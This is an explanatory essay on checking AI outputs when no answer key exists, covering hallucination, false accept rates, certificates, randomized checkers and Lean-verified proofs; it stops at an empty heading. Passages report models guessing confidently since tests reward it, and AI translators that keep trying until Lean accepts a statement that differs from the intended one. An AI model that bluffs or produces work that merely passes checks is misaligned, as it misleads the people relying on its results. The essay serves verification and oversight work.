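# Checking the correctness of AI outputs when the correct answer is not known

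## What does it mean to check an answer that nobody knows?

Checking an answer usually means comparing it with one that somebody already trusts. A teacher marks an exam against a key, and a bank tests a fraud detector on transactions that its analysts have already sorted. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also produce answers that nobody can check this way, including proofs of open mathematical problems, new programs, forecasts, and scientific hypotheses. People who receive these answers still have to decide whether to believe them.

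The solver is the model or system that produces an answer. A checker is any procedure, program, model or person that accepts or rejects the answer. Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the solver. A checker can often find evidence for or against an answer without ground truth. This evidence ranges from nearly conclusive to nearly worthless, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

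### Why a model's answers vary, and why they can be fluent and wrong

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge at any step, and in a long calculation an early difference may change the answer.

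Users can turn off this random choice by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. In theory the output should then never change, but in practice it does. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-235B received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many other users' requests share the server at that moment. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts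 came out identical, though identical texts can still be wrong.

A wrong answer can still read well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because the real date is in autumn.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, when a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. They prove that producing valid statements is in a sense harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model would mislabel statements if used as a classifier. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns to learn, whereas birthdays have none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once,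 we should expect a freshly pretrained model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. The other part concerns incentives. Most tests of AI models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, and developers tune their models to score well on such tests.

The mathematician John D. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, describes AI output as "plausible by construction". Careless human work tends to look careless, and readers rely on this cue, perhaps more than they realise, but they can't rely on it with AI output.

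### When there is no answer key

The standard way to measure a model is to give it questions with known answers. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025), lists the cases where this doesn't work. Experts may be too expensive or too slow to supply the answers, or the model may be better at the task than they are. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a program or a summary, have too many acceptable responses to list. Unsolved problems are the extreme case, because nobody knows the answer yet.

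Software testers met this difficulty decades before language models. Running a program on some input tests it only if one can tell a right output from a wrong one. The means of telling them apart is called a test oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In the early 1980s, Elaine Weyuker pointed out that testers assumed they had an oracle, but that for some programs they had none, or none that was practical to consult. The programs she called "non-testable" included those that people write to find an answer they don't already know. Someone who asks an AI to settle an open conjecture is in almost the same position.

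The test oracle problem is the problem of finding a substitute for a known correct answer. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the substitute they offered. The largest group, 317, relied on a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Another 245 derived an oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 used the fact that some behaviour, like a crash, is wrong for almost any program. The remaining 56 dealt with cases where there is no automatic oracle and a person has to check the output. The survey also defines ground truth as a "conceptual oracle" that always gives the right answer, though nobody can have one except in trivial cases. The definition is still useful because it gives meaning to the claim that a checker accepts a fifth of all wrong answers, even when nobody can yet say which answers those are.

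### Three questions that people confuse

"Did the AI get it right?" can mean at least three things: whether this answer is right, how often the model is right on questions of this kind, and whether the question's wording matches what its author meant.

A model's average accuracy is weak evidence of whether a particular answer is correct. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, start from the observation that accuracy is an average over many inputs and guarantees nothing for any particular one. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 open conjectures associated with the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and the other four models resolved none. But a solution counted only if it passed a checker built on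 Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, so the few solutions Astra did produce are correct, and its failures on other conjectures cast no doubt on them. Individual successes are also weak evidence of a model's average accuracy. The same paper criticizes companies for announcing the problems their models solve and not the ones they fail on, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator".

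Whether the question itself is right gets the least attention, and the clearest evidence that it should get more comes from Google DeepMind. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 of its answers. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of those, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid answers to some different question, often a trivial one. Sometimes the database had miscopied the problem, but more often a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia had picked the unintended one. In the case of problem 75 the database had copied Erdős faithfully and the mistake was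 in Erdős's own paper. (Even the 13 shrink on inspection. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and of the five that the team put forward as new, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four.)

Writing the question in a formal language removes ambiguity, but the translation can easily be wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 published theorems translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven further cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false.

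Such errors are probably more common among solved problems, which are the ones people hear about. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures about number sequences, a wrongly translated conjecture is likely to be easier to resolve than a correctly translated one. Feng's results, with 50 misread problems and 13 properly answered ones, seem to fit this pattern. Cook similarly thinks that, in formal proof generally, a user is far more likely to have proved the wrong thing than to have encountered a bug in the proof checker.

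### Sound checkers, complete checkers and the false accept rate

A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, and a complete checker accepts every right one. Barr and colleagues write D(a) when the checker accepts answer a and G(a) when a is right, so soundness is D(a) ⇒ G(a) and completeness is G(a) ⇒ D(a). Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A checker cannot always have both, and for undecidable problems no algorithm can give the right verdict on every case.

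Requiring perfect soundness can make a checker reject many correct chains of reasoning while it learns. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers an algorithm that must learn to check chains of reasoning, given a finite set of candidate checkers of which one is correct. If it may both accept wrong chains and reject correct ones, the number of mistakes it makes while learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If it must never accept a wrong chain, then for some sets of candidates it makes nearly as many mistakes as there are candidates, all of them rejections of correct chains.

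Most practical checkers are neither sound nor complete, so their failure rates matter. The false accept rate is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and it depends on whose wrong answers are being checked. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares the wrong answers of two Llama models on a set of mathematics problems, as scored by 19 reward models (models trained to rate answers). With a fixed pass mark, the larger Llama's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller one's under 16 of the 19. The difference disappeared when the experimenters reset the pass mark for each Llama so that 90% of its right answers passed. Anyone who moves to a stronger solver should therefore measure the checker's false accept rate again.

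Interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a solver it does not trust, offer a stronger kind of guarantee. Their soundness error is the chance that the checker accepts a false claim even when the solver chooses its strategy to deceive. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes six families of tasks with a proven soundness error below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) stresses, such a bound applies to each false claim separately. A measured false accept rate is an average over past cases, and it holds for new cases only to the extent that they resemble the past ones.

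### What a passed check is worth

Suppose a share p of the answers are right before any checking. The checker accepts a share a of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, f being the false accept rate. Answers that are right and accepted then make up p × a of the total, while answers that are wrong and accepted make up (1 − p) × f. Dividing the right ones by everything the checker accepted gives Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

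P(right, given accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

If a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right depends heavily on what share were right to begin with.

| | 80% right beforehand | 20% right beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 760 of 800 | 190 of 200 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 |
| All accepted answers | 800 | 350 |
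| Chance that an accepted answer is right | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The checker is the same in both columns. On routine questions its approval is good evidence that an answer is right, but on hard open problems, where most answers are wrong, an answer it approves is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/f, here 4.75, which turns odds of four to one into nineteen to one, but one to four into only about 1.2 to one. The best model in Adamczewski and Bloom's test had a success rate of 3%, and at that rate an accepted answer would be right about 13% of the time.

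A designer can also use the formula to decide what to fix. In the 20% column, accepting every right answer instead of 95% of them would raise the final figure only from 0.54 to 0.56. Raising it to 0.95 would require cutting the false accept rate to 1.25%. If f is zero, the result is 1 whatever the value of p, which is why a sound checker is so useful on problems that solvers nearly always get wrong.

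Real checkers can do worse than the one in the example. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI checkers on 500 AI answers to very hard exam questions, keeping the known solutions hidden from the checkers. Their percentages imply that 65 of the answers were right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simply asked to judge correctness, accepted 59 of the 65 right answers and 386 of the 435 wrong ones. Only 13% of the answers it accepted were right, the same share as in the full set. The most precise arrangement required two models to approve an answer at each of several stages. It accepted 16 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 40% of the answers it accepted were right, but it rejected three quarters of the right answers. Its verdicts were correct 85.4% of the time, compared with 87% for rejecting every answer.

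The same team then turned to 500 questions that users of the Stack Exchange websites had left unanswered for years. Answers to 144 of them passed an AI checker. People were able to check 91 of those answers and found 10 correct. Newer models have since overtaken all the ones used, so these rates are surely out of date, but a low p is still a problem for a better checker.

The same arithmetic applies to checkers that flag errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that flag invented citations in papers. If 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of those flagged by the best independent tool are actually invented.

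In all such calculations, p for an unsolved problem has to be estimated from similar questions with known answers, as in Nie's exam, or guessed. A second check multiplies the odds again only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, and often they are not. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, at least six of eight AI judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of 11,015 cases.

Without an answer key, a checker can draw on:

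- a certificate, extra information that comes with an answer and makes it quick to check
- a formal proof, which a computer can verify step by step
- relations that any right answer must satisfy, or that must hold between the outputs for related inputs (metamorphic relations)
- agreement or contradiction among repeated runs, or among different solvers
- the confidence that the solver states, if its record shows that the figure means something
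- the verdict of another model, or the solver's replies under questioning
- the outside world, by running the program, doing the experiment or waiting for the event
- people who know the subject, for as long as they can follow the answer

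## Which answers are easier to check than to find?

A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in well under a millisecond, but nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer recover the primes from a large enough product in a reasonable time. The encryption system RSA depends on this difficulty. The company behind RSA once published a list of such products as a challenge, including the 270-digit RSA-896. Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored it with the company's model Claude on 19 September 2026, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, of 135 digits each.

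*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). That is roughly 1,100 processors running the whole time. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them. The processors were otherwise idle, and the result was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*), though the 2,048-bit numbers used in real RSA keys remain out of reach for ordinary computers.

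Checking the result takes one multiplication, or about 18,000 one-digit products by the school method. A reader who does it doesn't have to trust Weis, Claude or the factoring software, because if a bug had produced wrong factors, their product would not be RSA-896.

The two factors are a certificate. Cook distinguishes certificates from consistency checks, which every right answer passes but some wrong ones pass too. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those is 449,391, and RSA-896 does end in 391. That is a consistency check, and plenty of wrong pairs would pass it. Only a true factorization survives the full multiplication. (Showing that neither factor splits further takes a test that each is prime, and fast ones exist.)

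We believe factoring is hard from experience, since nobody has proved that a fast method can't exist. In November 2026 there were rumours that an AI company had found one. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reports no public confirmation as of 25 November, and five days later Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, had no specific information to support the rumours. But the same post describes a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, for some lattice problems that cryptographers had thought hard even for quantum computers, so beliefs of this kind can be wrong. A fast factoring method would be very bad for RSA, but the certificate would still work.

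### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work grows with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of length n the number of steps stays below a fixed polynomial in n, such as 5n³. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that are quick to check. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that, for every input x,

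- if the answer is yes, V accepts x together with some certificate w whose length is at most polynomial in that of x
- if the answer is no, V rejects x together with every possible w.

So V is sound whatever the solver supplies, and complete as long as the solver supplies a valid w. For problems in coNP, the "no" answers have such certificates.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of someone at Meta trying to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a proposed group only requires looking up 44,850 pairs. Tens of thousands of other problems, including map colouring and route planning, are equivalent to this one in that a fast method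 for any of them would yield a fast method for all.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question, which was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and expects no proof in a lifetime "by man or machine", because nobody has a good approach. In November, AI settled VP ≠ VNP, a related question about calculations that use only addition and multiplication, but this leaves P versus NP open. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes VP ≠ VNP as an algebraic analogue that has counted as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

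The P versus NP question may matter less than its fame suggests to someone checking a particular answer. Fortnow points out that if P equals NP, the algorithm that shows it might be too slow to use, and that if P ≠ NP, programs might still solve the cases people care about.

Suppose that an AI searches Facebook and reports that no such group of 300 exists. A record of every group it ruled out would be too long to check, and without one, the report is only as reliable as the search was thorough. For this problem and its equivalents, every "no" has a short certificate only if NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Nobody has disproved it, and a disproof would also prove that P ≠ NP, so it would be at least as hard to find.

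Some problems, including factoring, have short certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. For example, RSA-896 has no factor, other than 1, with fewer than 135 digits. Weis's two 135-digit primes prove this, because any factor of a number is a product of some of its primes. Those 270 digits are enough to rule out every number between 1 and 10¹³⁴ as a factor.

### Certifying that nothing better exists

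"This is the best plan" is also a claim that no better plan exists. In linear programming, where the goal and the limits are all weighted sums of the unknowns, such claims always have a certificate.

Take a workshop that earns 3 on each chair and 4 on each table. Either one uses one plank, and there are 10 planks. A chair takes one hour and a table two, and there are 16 hours. An AI recommends 4 chairs and 6 tables, for a profit of 36. It is easy to see that the plan fits the limits, but less easy to see that no other plan earns more. For c chairs and t tables, however,

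2(c + t) + (c + 2t) = 3c + 4t

The left side is twice the planks used plus the hours used, so it is at most 2 × 10 + 16 = 36. The right side is the profit, so no plan earns more than 36. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate.

In general the task is to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where x now lists all the unknowns and c their profits. The certificate is a list y of multipliers, none of them negative, with Aᵀy ≥ c. Then

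c·x ≤ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) ≤ y·b

so y·b is a ceiling on the profit of every allowed plan. Finding the y with the lowest ceiling is the dual problem, and the duality theorem states that whenever a best plan exists, some y brings the ceiling down to exactly its profit. The certificate has one number per limit. A problem with a million limits needs a million multipliers, and checking them takes about one pass through the data. When no plan fits the limits at all, other multipliers combine them into an absurdity such as 0 ≤ −1. Even a solver that stops early can supply multipliers which prove that its plan is within, say, 2% of the best.

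This check can fail when the unknowns have to be whole numbers. The workshop's best plan happens to use whole numbers, but often the best whole-number plan falls below the ceiling. The solver then has to split the problem into cases and certify each one, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

The same growth affects SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to set true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds. A setting that works can be checked directly against the conditions. When no setting works, many solvers can print a proof of that. Suppose the conditions are "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c" and "not a or not c". The first two force a to be true and the last two force it to be false, so no setting works. A solver's proof is a list of such derived conditions that ends in a contradiction, and a separate, much simpler program checks that each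 one follows from what came before.

These proofs can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all get the same colour. Up to 7,824 it is possible, and the colouring that shows it fits into 978 bytes, at one bit per number. From 7,825 on it is impossible, and the proof of that took up almost 200 terabytes. Heule followed it with a two-petabyte proof about another colouring problem, which a checker with its own proof of correctness then verified. A computer can check every step of such a proof, but nobody would call it short, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for some families of formulas every proof built from this basic kind of step grows exponentially. (The formal proofs of ordinary mathematics are certificates in the same sense, usually of a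 far more manageable size.)

### Checking a matrix product by tossing coins

A checker that may toss coins can sometimes do without a certificate. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test whether AB = C for three square tables of numbers (matrices) with n rows and n columns. Computing AB by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' algorithm avoids computing it:

1. Toss a fair coin n times to get a column r of n entries, each 0 or 1.
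2. Compute Br, and then A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Reject C if the two results differ, and accept it if they agree.

The check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each multiplication takes about n² steps. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r = Cr.

A wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, in row i and column j. The checker accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr equals s + d·rⱼ, where s depends on the other coin tosses and not on rⱼ. For any value of s, the toss for rⱼ makes this entry either s or s + d. These differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the entry is nonzero with probability at least 1/2.

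For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the solver returns a matrix C with rows (4, 5) and (10, 8), which has one wrong entry.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 8) | (5, 8) | reject |
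| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (9, 18) | reject |

Two of the four equally likely columns expose the error. With new coin flips for each trial, a wrong C passes all 20 trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the 20 trials take about 6 billion steps, while computing the product directly takes a trillion multiplications.

The bound holds for every wrong C, even one designed to pass the check, provided the solver had no access to r when it produced C. The chances multiply across trials because the coin tosses are independent.

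Running a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, so the algorithm is useful to people who run one on rented computers. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking such outsourced computations, gives a version over a finite field F, a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication. A wrong product passes a single trial with probability at most 1/|F|, so one trial over a field of a billion elements is more reliable than 20 rounds of coin tosses. The check saves nothing when multiplying one matrix by one column, because it takes as much computation as redoing the multiplication. A passed check shows only that the computer did the model's arithmetic correctly, not that the model answered the user's question correctly.

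### Programs that check and correct other programs

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995), by Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, generalises the idea to a program P written to compute a function f. A checker receives one input x and may also run P on other inputs. With high probability, it must approve if P is right on every input and report a bug if P(x) is wrong. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, either verdict is acceptable. The notion grew out of interactive proofs, according to Mori and Itoh's *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*. A checker lets users test a particular output without proving P correct in general, which is often harder than writing P.

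A checker also has to be faster than any correct program for f, so it can't simply recompute the answer. Recomputing could also miss errors because, as Warmbrand (2003) warns in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, a mistake in one program is likely to turn up again in a second program for the same task.

Freivalds' algorithm is a checker of this kind that doesn't need to rerun P. Division is even simpler to check, by multiplying the answer by the divisor. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip divided certain numbers wrongly. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 it gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, and multiplying the chip's full answer by 3,145,727 gives a result 256 too small. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building such checkers into hardware and software, along with correctors that repair wrong answers.

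The correctors come from work by Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, which Warmbrand explains with the remainder function, x mod R. Suppose P gives the right remainder for at least four fifths of all inputs, but perhaps not for the user's x. The corrector picks a random number x₁, sets x₂ = x − x₁, runs P on both and adds the remainders. To find 1000 mod 7, for example, it might use 389 and 611, whose remainders are 4 and 2, and get 6. When x₁ is larger than x, the subtraction wraps around within a range that is a multiple of R, which leaves the remainder unchanged. Each of x₁ and x₂ is completely random on its own, so P gets each remainder wrong at most a fifth of the time and both right at least three fifths of the time. The corrector repeats this with new random numbers and returns the most common result. For multiplication modulo R, if P errs on at most one input in 16, 166 repetitions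 bring the risk of a wrong final answer below one in a million.

This needs some assurance that P is right most of the time, and Warmbrand describes a self-tester that provides it without an answer key. The tester picks random x₁ and x₂ and checks that P's remainders for them add up, modulo R, to its remainder for x₁ + x₂. A program that always answers 0 would pass this check, so the tester also checks that adding 1 to an input adds 1 to the remainder. A program that passes both tests often enough is very probably right on most inputs. The published tester for integer multiplication reliably passes programs that err on fewer than one input in 864 and reliably fails those that err on more than one in 16. Programs with error rates in between may pass or fail.

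All of this works only for functions where the answer to one question can be computed from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Multiplication of numbers, matrices and polynomials has this property, as does modular exponentiation. Interpreting a contract clause doesn't, because nobody can work out what the clause means by combining interpretations of random other clauses.

### Answers that come without a certificate

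Most of what people ask AI for every day, such as a summary, has no certificate. If a summary quotes its source, a program can confirm that the quotations are there, and a reader can look up each claim. But whether the summary left out something important depends on what the reader needed, which isn't stated precisely enough for a checker to apply. Finding an omission usually means reading the whole document, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

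It is fairly clear what makes a medical diagnosis correct, but the notes given to the model may not contain enough information to check it. Two different diseases can produce the same notes. When they do, nothing more the model writes can show which one the patient has, though a biopsy might.

For designs, a solver can certify that a bridge holds a given load according to a given set of equations, or that a delivery schedule is the cheapest for the costs it was given, but it can't certify that the equations and costs match the real world. Cook found this problem in aircraft collision-avoidance software that had a formal guarantee. The guarantee assumed, among other things, that both objects fly at precisely constant velocity and at precisely the same altitude. Cook notes that nobody would need the software if those assumptions held.

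## What does a computer-checked proof establish?

A certificate can in principle settle a theorem in pure mathematics completely, because the theorem makes no claim about real aircraft or real costs. The certificate is a formal proof, and a computer can check each of its steps against fixed logical rules. People have produced such proofs for decades, but slowly. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can fill space, took about 20 person-years and came to some 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

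With AI, writing formal proofs takes much less work. Autoformalization, the translation by AI of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, became practical during 2026. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI had written in 11 days. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody can read 17 million lines in a day, so the certification can't have depended on a person reading the whole proof.

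### How Lean checks a proof

Both proofs are in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 and which is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. A Lean file contains statements and proofs. A statement may be about numbers, shapes or a computer program, and it can be written in Lean whether or not it is true.

Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every object has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "A and B" is a pair made up of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is therefore a function that takes a pair and swaps its halves. Lean works out the type of what the function returns and compares it with the statement. Without the swap, the function would return a proof of "A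 and B", and Lean would reject it because the types would not match. A long proof consists of a great many such steps, and checking them takes no mathematical insight.

The kernel is the part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. The rest of Lean helps people and AI models write proofs in a form the kernel can check. Proof writers leave out most of the detail, and other programs fill it in. If those programs get it wrong, the kernel should reject the result, so it doesn't matter how the proof was found or how many attempts failed first.

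Few people write a computer-checked proof from scratch. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. More than 700 contributors wrote its 2.5 million lines. An author who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

Every proof ultimately depends on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one allows an element to be chosen from any nonempty collection, and one lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. Authors can add other axioms, and an author who added the Riemann hypothesis could then prove it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, called "sorry", for proofs that the author hasn't written yet. Readers can use Lean to list every axiom and placeholder that a theorem depends on. In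 a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) accepted that an author might add an axiom for an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thought that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Concluding that "the Riemann hypothesis is true" takes more than that. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, sets out four questions to ask, particularly when AI wrote the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities based their certificate on the same four questions.

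### Is the statement right?

Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This compiles without an error, but it is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

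People would notice this slip quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then passes the check and nothing looks wrong.

The Riemann hypothesis was about as safe from this as a statement can be. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement in a journal paper 16 months before Alpöge's proof, so nobody wrote it to suit that proof. In ordinary notation it reads: for every complex number s, if

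- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s ≠ 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2. Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. It has well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which the hypothesis leaves out. The formula has n + 1 in it because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, whereas a function in Lean has to return something for every input.

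A statement is harder to check when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting results beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is decent evidence against some mistakes, such as leaving a group off the list, which would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But it is no evidence against a definition that lets too many groups onto the list, because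 that might make the theorem easier to prove.

A paper and its Lean code can also be about different theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, with Lean code for 290 of the results. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the conjecture itself has not passed the Lean check.

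OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Three retractions are too few to show that Lean helped, because three papers picked at random from the 722 would all lack Lean code about one time in five.

For a single paper, checking the statement can be manageable. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a researcher with little programming experience reports that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough to check confidently that AI had formalized their own papers correctly. Knowing exactly what the theorems were meant to say makes this check easier.

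Whole textbooks are harder to formalize. In May 2026, a group at Meta announced that it had autoformalized a large part of 26 textbooks, which Hales lists among the year's milestones. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who looked at the result and were much less impressed. Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reader of that part could not find a single one without a fatal error. Another reader found that the algebraic geometry folder had succeeded only on material that Mathlib already contained. These comments cover only two of the 26 books. Every line of the code compiled, and Meta had used other AI models to check that the translations were faithful, but neither safeguard caught the errors.

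### Can a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can, for every mathematical text, either give a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists. Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook.

1. The textbook gives a numbered list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ.
2. It picks one of them, p, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
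3. It sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, N does not exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark in that case.

An AI that keeps trying until Lean accepts something will not refuse to translate the definition. Lean's function for "the smallest number in this set" returns 0 when the set is empty, so N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. The translation compiles, but it defines a number that the textbook's definition doesn't supply.

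The theorem is that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial on the list whether N exists. This holds even for an algorithm that is given correct answers to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve. A second theorem replaces the condition on n with longer chains of "for all" and "there exists". Each extra link makes the problem harder, without limit. The paper summarises this by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a fixed level of this hierarchy.

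The result is correct, but I would be wrong to read it as a forecast about ordinary papers, and so would anyone else.

The theorem covers translators that must give a verdict on every text, including texts designed to make them fail. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I can't tell", and it gives no estimate of how often translations of real papers go wrong. Translating the remark as "if N exists, then …" would require no decision, but that is arguably a different claim from the textbook's. In practice, as with Meta's textbooks, successful compilation is no evidence that a translation is faithful.

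### Does the code compile?

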